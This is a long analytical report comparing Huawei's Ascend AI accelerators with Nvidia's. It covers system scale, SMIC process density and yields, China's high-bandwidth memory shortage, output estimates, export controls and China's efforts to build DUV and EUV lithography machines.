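Huawei's Atlas 950 uses 114 times as many chips as Nvidia's system to get about 6.4 times the computing power, according to published figures. Xu said in 2025 that it would have 6.7 times the computing power. He put the chip ratio at 56.8 because Nvidia was then counting the two halves of each Rubin chip separately. Seven of Nvidia's racks would outperform the full Atlas 950, which fills 1,000 square metres. In early 2025 one Nvidia chip matched about three of Huawei's at BF16. At the end of 2026 a Rubin matches about seven at BF16 and more than 17 at FP8.

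It is also unclear whether anyone has a full-size Atlas 950. Huawei showed one with 1,024 accelerators in July 2026, and Tom's Hardware could not find the full 8,192-chip version on the company's website, although Huawei says Atlas 950 systems are in large-scale commercial use. The 1,024-chip version has about four-fifths of the FP8 speed of a single Rubin rack. Huawei's next announced system will link 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, down from the 15,488 it planned in 2025. The analyst Rui Ma, quoted in dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026), thought the smaller size raised questions about Huawei's plans to scale up.

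Another Chinese company, Sugon, exhibited a cluster of 100,000 accelerator cards in Shanghai in July 2026, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). Huawei's 8,192 and Nvidia's 72 are counts of chips linked so tightly that they behave like one computer. A cluster joins many such machines over slower networks, so its total is not comparable with those figures.

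### When many weak chips can replace a few strong ones

Weaker chips substitute well for stronger ones when the work splits into independent pieces. If a million people each ask a chatbot a question, the questions can be processed separately, so 5,000 slow chips can serve them about as well as 1,000 fast ones, as long as the model fits on the hardware and each reply comes quickly enough. Training is harder to split because the chips must exchange results after each small step, and none can continue until the exchange finishes.

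Suppose a training step takes Nvidia's 72-chip system one second, with 0.9 seconds spent on arithmetic and 0.1 on exchanging data between chips. Huawei's 384-chip system has 1.7 times the total speed, so it finishes the arithmetic in 0.54 seconds. If its data exchange also takes 0.1 seconds, the step takes 0.64 seconds. If the exchange takes five times as long because there are about five times as many chips, the step takes 1.04 seconds, slightly longer than on Nvidia's system.

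This is why Huawei has put so much work into the links. Copper cables carry data fast but can connect two cabinets at most, so CloudMatrix, which fills 16, needs optical connections. Its 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back, add to its power use. For the Atlas 950, Xu reported a delay of 2.1 microseconds between chips in different cabinets, compared with about 3 microseconds for existing technology.

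Breakdowns also become more frequent as the number of chips grows. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a 72-chip machine would have a failure about every 25 days and an 8,192-chip machine about every five hours. Xu said that Huawei had made its optical links 100 times more reliable and that the system could switch away from a faulty link before the software detected the fault.

Electricity is less of an obstacle in China. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 the country will have enough spare power for 280 gigawatts of data centres running American hardware. If the chips needed 2.5 times the energy, the same power would support computing equivalent to 110 gigawatts of American hardware, which Rhodium still considers ample to match American computing capacity. The higher energy use would matter more to a foreign customer with a strained grid.

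China has a limited supply of AI chips, and a design that needs five times as many chips to match one Nvidia rack uses up that supply five times as fast. Patel and colleagues made this point in 2025, when TSMC had produced most of the processors inside Huawei's 910C through an intermediary. Using more chips can give one Chinese developer a machine as fast as an American one, but the whole industry cannot do this unless China's factories make far more chips.

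### Software and the evidence from use

By late 2026 Chinese developers were running many models on Huawei chips but training few of the leading ones on them. In early 2025 Huawei's cloud business served DeepSeek's models to a fast-growing number of users. Xu said that Huawei's engineers worked from January to the end of April so that the 910B and 910C could keep up with demand. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how to run DeepSeek's models on the 384-chip system, with separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing answers. By September 2025 Huawei had delivered more than 300 of these systems to over 20 customers.

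The surge in use also brought complaints about Huawei's software. Xu said customers had raised "many issues" after DeepSeek published its models, and Huawei promised to open most of CANN's source code by the end of 2025, which would let outside programmers fix problems themselves. The 950 series also has a new architecture. Earlier Ascend chips applied one instruction to a whole block of data at a time. The new ones can also run many separate threads, which is closer to how Nvidia's chips work and should make them easier to program. But for now developers have to rework code they wrote for the 910C, and Tom's Hardware suggests this as one reason the Atlas 950 seems to be spreading slowly.

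DeepSeek is the best-documented case. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and had returned to Nvidia chips for training while using Ascend to run the finished model. In 2026 DeepSeek announced plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to Inc. Russia. Their combined computing power at FP8 would equal that of about 9,000 Nvidia Rubin chips. In late November DeepSeek updated DeepInfer, its software for running models, with improvements for the 950DT.

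That work cut the chip's shortfall in running models to less than threefold, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 960DT e 980*, which does not name the Nvidia chip used for comparison. If it was Blackwell, the hardware alone would explain a shortfall of about threefold, since Blackwell has five times the 950DT's FP8 speed and twice its memory speed. DeepSeek's programmers would then have closed most of the software gap for this one task. If it was an older chip, much of the software gap remains.

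China's leading developers still train on Nvidia hardware, according to Inc. Russia. *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* (2026), an article from 5 December, reports the same of DeepSeek's large models. Huawei has trained models on its own Ascend chips, including the 135-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra in 2025, so large-scale training on them is possible. But Huawei designs both the chips and their CANN software, so it can overcome problems that would stop a customer. Huawei said in September 2026 that tests of the 950DT had given "good results" and that it expected numerous Chinese developers to start training on it in 2027. If DeepSeek or Moonshot trains a flagship model on the 950DT, that will be much stronger evidence of the chip's suitability for training than any specification.

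### Two years, or five to ten?

In June 2025, David Sacks estimated that China was one and a half to two years behind in chip design. Comparing chips made with the same manufacturing technology comes closest to testing design skill alone. Huawei's 910C consists of two processors side by side, each with about 390 teraflops at BF16, and TSMC made most of those processors with 7 nm technology. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also made at 7 nm, reached 312 teraflops in 2020. So Huawei's designers got at least as much out of that technology as Nvidia's had a few years earlier. This supports Sacks's estimate, but it is weak evidence of how well Huawei would design for the newer processes that it cannot use.

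For the chip as sold, his figure slightly understated the gap even at the time, because the H100 was already more than two and a half years old and the 910C did not quite match it. According to TechSpot, Huawei's founder said his company's chips were a generation behind the best American ones, which is roughly two years counting from Hopper to Blackwell. At the end of 2026, two years or a little more is still a fair estimate of the gap in memory, but it is much too short for FP8 arithmetic.

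Lee Haiming's estimate that China lags by five to ten years, made at the SEMICON China trade fair in March 2026, is weaker evidence than it looks. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip industry leaders admit the country lags five to ten years* presents it as a figure for AI chips, but the estimate also covers chips for cars, and data centres use general-purpose processors, memory and power chips as well. Lee works for Chongqing Xinlian, a factory that focuses on chips for cars, and the article gives no method for the estimate. The specifications support five years only as the time Huawei will take to reach Rubin's arithmetic speed, and nothing in them supports ten.

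Charlie Chan, an analyst at the bank Morgan Stanley, thinks Huawei is narrowing the gap through packaging, rack design and optical networks, Inc. Russia reports. His view concerns whole systems, and the figures for memory and links support it. But the gap between individual chips widened in 2026, when Nvidia moved from Blackwell to Rubin.

The 960DT will soon test the more pessimistic forecasts. The Council on Foreign Relations speaker expected no Chinese equal of the H200 for two years, which was consistent with Huawei's 2025 roadmap, where the Ascend 960 was due at the end of 2027. The 960DT is now due by the end of March 2027, and on paper it beats the H200 on every measure in the table. If Huawei delivers it in quantity and to specification, China will have matched a 2024 chip a little under three years after its release.

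## Chip manufacturing: process, yield, memory and volume

Huawei designs the Ascend 960DT but depends on other companies to build it in quantity. SMIC makes the processors, and memory makers supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside them. SMIC's manufacturing process is about five years behind TSMC's, but the shortage of memory is probably the bigger problem for Huawei in 2026.

### SMIC's processes and TSMC's

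Because node names are only labels, engineers compare processes by transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre. Density varies across a chip, so the usual measure is a weighted average of the densities of two common circuit elements, a simple logic gate (60%) and a flip-flop, which stores one bit (40%).

SMIC calls its advanced processes N+1, N+2 and N+3, and all three are versions of 7 nm technology. TechInsights took apart Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone and found that SMIC had made its Kirin 9030 processor with N+3 (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025). Ahmad and Wagner then cut up a Kirin 9030 Pro and a cheap MediaTek phone chip made with TSMC's N6 process, and measured both under an electron microscope (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, 2026). N+3 had a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, and N6 had 107.7 million.

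| SMIC process | First product | Density | Nearest TSMC process | TSMC in volume | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+2 | Kirin 9000S, 2023 | about 93 | N7 | 2018 | 5 years |
| N+3 | Kirin 9030, late 2025 | 113 | N6 | 2020 | 5 years |
| N+4 (planned) | Ascend 970, late 2028 | about 138 | N5 | 2020 | 8 years |

The N+2 density is calculated from the size of its circuit cells, and the N+4 density is Ahmad and Wagner's estimate. The N+4 date assumes that the Ascend 970 will use the process, as Epoch AI expects. Huawei usually puts a new process into a phone before an accelerator, so N+4 could arrive sooner and the lag could be seven years or less. In 2020, shortly before American controls cut it off from TSMC, Huawei was one of the first companies to sell chips made on TSMC's N5 process, and it has not had a chip that dense since.

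Nvidia's Rubin uses TSMC's N3P process, which has a density of about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, while the processors in Huawei's Ascend 950 and 960 are made on SMIC's N+3. TSMC plans a 1.6 nm-class process for 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one for 2029, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's throughout. On that forecast, SMIC's lag in years would still grow.

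Density also makes SMIC's process look better than it is. Huawei's SMIC-made Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the chips in the best Android phones of three years earlier. Apple's small low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5, though part of that difference comes from Apple's designs rather than the manufacturing process.

### Printing one layer in several passes

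SMIC has no EUV machines. One exposure with immersion DUV light can print parallel lines no closer than about 80 nm apart, measured centre to centre. The finest wires in N+3 are 32.5 nm apart, so SMIC has to build up the pattern in stages, which is called multiple patterning.

The simplest version is to print every other line in one exposure and the missing lines in another, which works only if the two exposures line up to within a few nanometres. A more reliable version uses the first set of lines to position the rest. The factory prints a row of temporary ridges, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the ridges. It then removes the ridges, leaving two thin walls where each one stood. The walls form twice as many lines at half the spacing, and the factory uses them as a stencil to etch the wafer. If it repeats the coating and etching on the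 walls, the number of lines doubles again. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes the fins of its N+3 transistors this way, starting with ridges 128 nm apart and ending with fins 32 nm apart. The method produces only long parallel lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into a circuit.

In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) assumed that each 7 nm wafer needs 60 passes through an immersion lithography machine and that one machine makes 165 passes an hour. Fifteen machines running nonstop could then process about 30,000 wafers a month. If a finer process needed 80 passes, the same machines could process only about 22,000.

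The same 2023 analysis estimated that doing without EUV would raise the cost of lithography for a 5 nm process by 55 to 60%. Lithography accounts for about 30% of the cost of processing a wafer, so the total cost per wafer would rise by a little under 20%. A Korean press report reposted on the forum SemiWiki put SMIC's expected 5 nm price at 50% above TSMC's. This is compatible with the wafer estimate, which leaves out the cost of the chips that SMIC has to throw away.

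The more serious problem is that extra passes spoil chips. Each pass is another chance for a particle to land on the wafer or a pattern to be slightly out of place. If each extra pass spoiled 1% of the chips, 20 extra passes would spoil about 18%. SMIC's next steps all add passes. N+3 needs the double doubling for its fins and its finest layer of wires. Ahmad and Wagner think N+4 would need it for at least one more layer of wires and probably two. They think each step is feasible but expect N+4 to take longer and cost more than N+3 did.

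### From wafers to accelerators

If defects fall at random across a wafer, a standard approximation for the yield, or share of working chips, is:

Yield = e^(−A × D)

A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. Because area is in the exponent, defects lower the yield of large chips far more than that of small ones. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² Kirin phone chip with a yield of 70%, which implies a D of about 0.26. At that defect density, an 800 mm² chip, close to the largest a lithography machine can print, would have a yield of only 12%.

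This probably explains why Huawei's newer Ascend 950 has two processors of only about 400 mm² each, while the 910C has two of about 665 mm², mostly from TSMC. The table shows how the smaller size affects output. It assumes that SMIC supplies Huawei with 7,000 wafers a month, or 84,000 a year, which is what Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to produce for AI chips in 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. It also assumes a D of 0.26, two processors per accelerator, and the loss of one in five accelerators during packaging.

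| | Two 665 mm² processors (910C) | Two 400 mm² processors (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Processors that fit on a 300 mm wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working processors per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Finished accelerators per wafer | 5.7 | 20 |
| Finished accelerators per year | about 480,000 | about 1.7 million |

The same wafers give three and a half times as many accelerators with the smaller processors, though each accelerator has less silicon to calculate with. Huawei would get about 960,000 accelerators a year if the yield of the 400 mm² processor were 20%, and about 2.9 million if it were 60%. The formula ignores chips that work but run too slowly, and the common practice of switching off a faulty part of a chip and selling the rest.

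The published estimates don't settle which yield is right. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited a figure of about 20% from unnamed industry sources. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to reach 30% on Huawei's AI chips by the end of 2025, but that figure comes from an excerpt of its report posted on social media. Tom's Hardware reported that four out of five chips were failing for Cambricon, the Chinese chip designer that hopes to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026. The Korean report expected about 30% for SMIC's 5 nm process. Wccftech reported that a Chinese tipster claimed 60 to 70% for the same process and that another leaker said that figure was made up.

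Most of these figures fall between 20% and 30%, and none comes from a named person at SMIC or one of its customers. They are also hard to compare without knowing the chip's size, since one process can have a yield of 70% on phone chips and 12% on very large ones. In 2023, Patel and colleagues heard from contacts in China that SMIC's defect density was about 0.14, roughly twice TSMC's. That would give the 400 mm² processor a yield of 57%. If their contacts were right, either SMIC has had much more trouble with N+3 than with N+2, or it loses many chips for reasons other than random defects.

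Huawei competes with other companies for wafers and also needs some for its own phones. Making 30 million phone chips a year at a 70% yield would take about 8,000 wafers a month, more than the whole allocation in the example. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint than design ability. According to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026), SMIC ran its factories at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and still could not meet demand, and it was the only Chinese company mass-producing 7 nm-class processors for other firms.

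More capacity is coming. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to its rival Hua Hong on the government's orders. TrendForce describes officials pressing Hua Hong to move into advanced chips. Huawei is also building its own factories.

### The memory shortage

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) already called high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the bottleneck in September 2025. An HBM stack holds eight or more memory chips wired together vertically. CXMT, the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary memory, is the main Chinese candidate to replace the HBM imports that Washington banned in December 2024.

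In October 2026 CXMT was preparing to start limited production of HBM3E, the generation of high-bandwidth memory used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported that CXMT's yields were 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at the South Korean leader SK Hynix. It also reported that in tests CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. SK Hynix and Samsung began making HBM3E commercially in 2024, which would put CXMT two years behind, but people familiar with the company estimated three to five years, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. The longer estimate is more convincing, because CXMT's product performs like the memory in Nvidia's H100 of 2022 and CXMT is still making it in small batches. In November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's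 memory industry in 2026* found that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume.

Stacking memory chips compounds yield losses. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimated that 35% of CXMT's memory chips for eight-layer HBM3 passed their tests and that 70% of the stacks survived assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. If the assembly losses came evenly from each layer, each layer would have about a 96% chance of success, and 59% of 12-layer stacks would survive assembly.

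CXMT also has little commercial reason to make HBM. An ordinary memory wafer holds more than three times as many bits as an HBM wafer and earns a higher margin because of a worldwide memory shortage. At the end of 2025 CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM, and it did not mention HBM in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Wang and colleagues expect it to use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, but they assume that the government will push it to make more.

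For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC, could supply enough HBM for about 240,000 of the 96 GB version of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chip. The estimate assumes that production reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the very end of the year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator. Without those two assumptions, it would be four times as high. The reports from October and November suggest that 240,000 is more likely too high than too low, since CXMT had barely begun production and nobody had confirmed that XMC was making any HBM.

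Huawei has relied on imported memory. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms bought about 13 million HBM stacks before the ban took effect, and assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 of its 910B chips, with four stacks each, and 610,000 of its 910C chips, with eight. Those took about 6.1 million stacks, or 7.6 million if one package in five failed. At that failure rate, the remaining 2.8 million stacks were enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Smuggled memory saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000, so Huawei could make about 430,000 in 2026 before the stockpile ran out.

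Smuggling will probably continue, but nobody knows how much memory it brings in. Epoch AI bases its estimate, which it calls highly speculative, on unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung products. Wang and colleagues describe firms outside China shipping partly assembled systems, from which Chinese companies remove the HBM for reuse. Reuters reported that memory from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese chip designers have raised their prices by 20 to 50%.

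Huawei has also responded to the shortage by designing a chip, the Ascend 950PR, that uses cheaper, slower memory, probably of a type that CXMT makes in quantity. Huawei calls this memory HBM too, but Epoch AI points out that in what appears to be a photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the processors to be HBM. So Huawei can make the 950PR in large numbers, while its output of the 950DT, the version for training and for generating answers, depends on real HBM.

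### Chinese output and Nvidia's

| Source | What it counts | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, in The Decoder | Huawei, 2025 | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | Huawei, 2025 | 800,000 |
| Center for a New American Security | All Chinese makers, 2026 | under 445,000 |
| Epoch AI | Huawei, 2026 | 1.5 million |
| Epoch AI | Nvidia, 2025 | 4.5 million |
| Epoch AI | Nvidia, 2026 | 5.9 million |

The two estimates for 2025 agree, but estimates for 2026 differ by a factor of more than three. The Center for a New American Security's figure follows from its statement that 890,000 of Nvidia's H200s would be more than twice China's likely output. People familiar with Huawei's plans gave Bloomberg a number in between, expecting about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026 and up to 1.6 million processors across the whole Ascend range, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025).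 At two processors per accelerator, 1.6 million processors would make up to 800,000 accelerators.

Epoch AI's calculation is the most detailed, and its total is close to the 1.5 million chips that Huawei expects to ship in 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal. Half of Epoch's total is 950PRs. The rest is the 430,000 910Cs, the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory, and another 80,000 950DTs with smuggled memory. Epoch takes its forecasts of memory output from SemiAnalysis, so the two sources are not fully independent. The wafer example above gives enough processors for a total of that size at a yield of 35%, but not at 20%.

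In 2026, Nvidia will make about four times as many accelerators as Huawei, and each will be several times more powerful, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The four-to-one ratio depends on Huawei's use of stockpiled and smuggled memory that China cannot replace. Without that memory, Huawei would make only about 990,000 accelerators, 240,000 of them with HBM. Nvidia would then make about 25 accelerators for every Huawei chip with HBM.

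The gap in volume may matter more than the gap in process generations. SMIC's older process gives Huawei about half the transistor density that Nvidia gets from TSMC. Huawei can make up for that by using twice as much silicon, and it plans to get most of the gains in its Ascend 960 and 970 from larger packages. It can't make up for a memory shortage this way, because extra silicon is of little use if the chip has to wait for data.

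Epoch AI estimated the effects of chip quantity and quality separately. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of it. In 2028, after CXMT's expansion, Nvidia would have 11 times as much memory and nine times as much computing power per gigabyte, so chip quality would matter almost as much as quantity. The model also assumes that memory remains the limit on production until 2028. If wafers or packaging ran short first, Huawei would make fewer chips than estimated. The 15 designers covered by Liang and Li may well be short of wafers already while Huawei, SMIC's most important customer for AI chips, is short of memory.

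### Whether controls widen the gap or speed up substitution

SMIC's best process, a refined 7 nm, is three generations behind TSMC's 2 nm. By that measure, the founder of AMEC, a Chinese maker of etching machines, was too pessimistic in 2023 in describing a gap of five generations in chipmaking. SMIC has kept improving since the controls began, but the lag is likely to grow from five years to seven or eight by 2028. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that China "is not closing the gap with Intel, Samsung and TSMC."

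Huawei's history is better evidence that controls opened a gap. In 2020 Huawei was buying the same TSMC process as Apple. Without controls, SMIC would still have been behind TSMC, but Huawei would not have needed SMIC.

Others argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not otherwise have won. A Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 Chinese technology executives in June 2026 found that their firms planned to spend 46% of their accelerator budgets on Chinese chips over the following year, up from 30%. SMIC's profit more than doubled in the third quarter, and industry observers told the state newspaper Global Times that the shift to domestic chips was now irreversible whether Washington tightened or relaxed its rules (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

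SMIC's profits are weak evidence about advanced chips. Its co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said in August that the surge in demand came mostly from other chips that AI data centres need, such as those for power management. Market share also doesn't measure technical progress, since Chinese firms could buy nearly all their accelerators at home and still have far fewer and worse ones than American firms.

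In Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint accepts that controls slowed China's most advanced work in the short term, but thinks the state can keep funding it without worrying about returns. CXMT has had this kind of support. Investment funds owned by the city of Hefei paid for about 80% of its first phase and stayed invested while it built up losses of 36.65 billion yuan, about $5 billion. It made its first annual profit in 2025. CXMT would earn more from ordinary memory than from HBM, but it is working on HBM largely because the controls created a shortage that Beijing wants to end.

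In 2023, Patel, Ahmad and Xie argued that the controls had failed because China could still buy nearly every tool it needed. They expected a 5 nm-class process with a density above 130 by 2025 or 2026. They also calculated that 30,000 wafers a month at a yield of 50% would give China more than 10 million processors the size of Nvidia's H100 each year. SMIC delivered N+3 on time, but with a density of 113, and Huawei will make about 1.5 million accelerators this year. The forecast was made under weaker controls than China has since faced. Patel and colleagues had noted that no rule then limited the equipment for making HBM, and Washington added HBM and more tools to its controls in 2024. SMIC reached N+3 with immersion DUV machines, which China could still import, but a shortage of HBM now limits China's accelerator output because China could no longer buy HBM openly and had not learned to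 make it.

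## Lithography machines

SMIC prints its most advanced chips with imported Dutch machines. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, and no Chinese factory has confirmed that it uses a Chinese immersion machine for volume production. Forecasts of when China will have machines of its own run from 2027 to the 2040s. Much of that spread exists because forecasters are predicting different events.

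### How a scanner prints a pattern

A lithography machine, also called a scanner, works like a slide projector that shrinks the picture instead of enlarging it. It shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and its optics focus a smaller image onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The scanner then moves the wafer slightly and prints the next copy, as ASML's *Lithography principles* explains. The factory develops the coating, which removes part of it, and the remaining coating protects the wafer beneath it while an etching machine cuts into the exposed areas. A chip has dozens of layers, and each has to line up with the ones below it.

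Light spreads out when it passes through a fine pattern, and the finer the pattern, the wider it spreads. Optics that are too narrow to catch the spreading light cannot form a sharp image. Engineers calculate the smallest feature a machine can print with a formula called the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML writes as:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD is the critical dimension, the width of the smallest feature. For a row of identical lines separated by gaps of the same width, it is the half-pitch, which is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. It is the refractive index of the material between the lens and the wafer multiplied by the sine of the cone's half-angle, so it can't exceed 1 in air. Water has an index of about 1.44 for 193 nm light, which is why immersion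 machines can reach 1.35. k1 covers the rest of the process, such as the angle of the lighting, the design of the mask and the chemistry of the coating. Its physical limit for a single exposure is 0.25.

| Type of machine | Wavelength | NA | k1 | Half-pitch in one exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV without water | 193 nm | 0.93 | 0.28 | 58 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.28 | 40 nm |
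| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.3 | 12 nm |
| Newest EUV ("high-NA") | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 0.3 | 7 nm |

The results are approximate because k1 depends on the factory. ASML's *EUV Lithography* gives a resolution of 13 nm for the standard EUV machines, which corresponds to a k1 of about 0.32. EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than DUV light, but a standard EUV machine has only a quarter of the numerical aperture of an immersion machine, so its features are only a little more than three times smaller.

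ASML's *Pushing k1 further* describes two ways to lower k1. An array of 4,000 adjustable mirrors shapes the light before it reaches the mask, and software simulates the printing and alters the mask to cancel out distortions. Even at k1's lower limit of 0.25, an immersion machine cannot print a half-pitch below about 36 nm in one exposure. The finest wires in SMIC's N+3 process have a half-pitch of about 16 nm, so SMIC needs multiple patterning to make them. An EUV machine could print them in one exposure.

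### What makes EUV difficult

Air, glass and nearly every other material absorb EUV light, so the beam has to travel through a vacuum and the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mask is also a mirror. Each mirror absorbs about 30% of the light that hits it, so after 11 reflections only about 2% is left. A 250-watt source, the kind ASML introduced for commercial production in 2018 and 2019, puts roughly 5 watts on the wafer. Every exposure needs a certain amount of light, so a machine with a weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer.

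A laser makes the light by hitting droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turning them into plasma at 200,000 °C, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). Tin from the plasma slowly dirties the collector, the large mirror that gathers the light. Raising the power produces more heat and more debris.

The mirrors take months to make. The largest ones in ASML's newest machines are 1 metre across and smooth to within tens of picometres, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. A silicon atom is about 200 picometres wide, so the average bump is much smaller than an atom.

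Speed and accuracy also work against each other in the stage that carries the wafer. At 125 wafers an hour, the machine has 29 seconds to print about 100 copies of the pattern on each wafer, aligning each copy with the layer below to within a nanometre or two. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* points out that a machine with excellent resolution is no use for mass production if it handles only one wafer an hour.

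ASML buys much of this technology from others. It has about 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine contains more than 100,000 parts, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), a study for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development.

### Chinese immersion machines

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has worked on DUV machines since its founding in 2002. Its only steady sales have been of scanners that use 365 nm light, a much older technology, and chipmakers have mostly used SMEE's machines for packaging. In 2011 it built a prototype for 90 nm chips that uses 193 nm light without water, but sales have been negligible. SMEE reportedly introduced an immersion machine for 28 nm chips, the SSA/800-10W, in 2023. Tom's Hardware argues that deliveries would have left traces in procurement records, component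 orders, job advertisements or scientific papers, and none has turned up.

Yuliangsheng, a younger company with ties to Huawei, seems to have got further. SMIC has been testing one of its immersion machines since September 2025, according to a summary on Slashdot. Low and colleagues judge the machine roughly equal to ASML's 2007 model, which would put the backward-looking gap in immersion lithography at 18 years.

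In July 2026 two news organisations reported that China had started making immersion machines in series. The Information, a technology news site, wrote that a state-backed Shanghai company planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Potkin's Reuters report, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna. Two state-owned shareholders set it up in 2023, and it has taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT were due to receive the first machines in 2026. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

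Patel, Ahmad and Xie's figures imply that five machines as good as ASML's could handle about 10,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, more than the 7,000 that Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to make for AI chips in 2025. But the Chinese machines are almost certainly much worse. Potkin's source said they needed more testing and were still far from matching ASML's. The reports did not give their speed or say which process nodes they were for. Analysts at JP Morgan wrote that what matters in high-volume production is "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs". Overlay is how accurately each layer lands on the last. Some critical parts still come from Japan, and delays at local suppliers held back output in 2026, according to Slashdot.

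Factories also need time to adopt a new scanner. Tom's Hardware estimates that a factory needs about a year to compare the first machine with ASML's and develop recipes for it, then another year to qualify several machines for a single layer of a chip. A scanner that arrived at SMIC in late 2026 would be unlikely to print even one layer of commercial chips before late 2028.

### The EUV prototype

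Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret government project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. It filled nearly an entire factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. The team had failed to match ASML's compact design and enlarged the machine to get more power. The account rests mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, and no outsider has described inspecting the machine.

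Former ASML engineers, some of them working under false names, built the prototype by reverse engineering. They used parts from older ASML machines, parts from ASML's suppliers that reached China through secondhand markets, and export-restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines while cameras film their desks, and earn bonuses for success. The main weakness is the optics, because the researchers have struggled to get mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

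Chinese companies have shown some EUV components in public. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024 by alumni of a Tsinghua University laboratory, exhibited a tin-plasma light source at a trade fair in Shanghai but did not switch it on. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, the company said it produces more than 15 watts and that 90% of its components are domestic. ASML's early demonstration machines had about 10 watts in 2007, but ASML measures power after the collector has gathered the light, while Langdao's figure probably refers to the plasma itself. Langdao's other specifications support that reading, since its laser delivers 1,000 watts and a little over 2% of that becomes EUV light, which would give about 20 watts at the plasma.

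Staff at the fair said that even a low-power source would take three to five years to reach volume production. World Journal's *打破壟斷？中國國產EUV光源樣機現身* lists the hardest parts as the laser, a stable tin-droplet generator and a durable collector. SiCarrier, Yuliangsheng's parent company, has pursued a different source that makes plasma with an electrical discharge. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* compares that source to Western technology from 15 years ago and calls it 20 times less powerful. In 2011 ASML shipped one scanner with a discharge source to the Belgian research centre imec, but it chose the tin-droplet method for its commercial machines.

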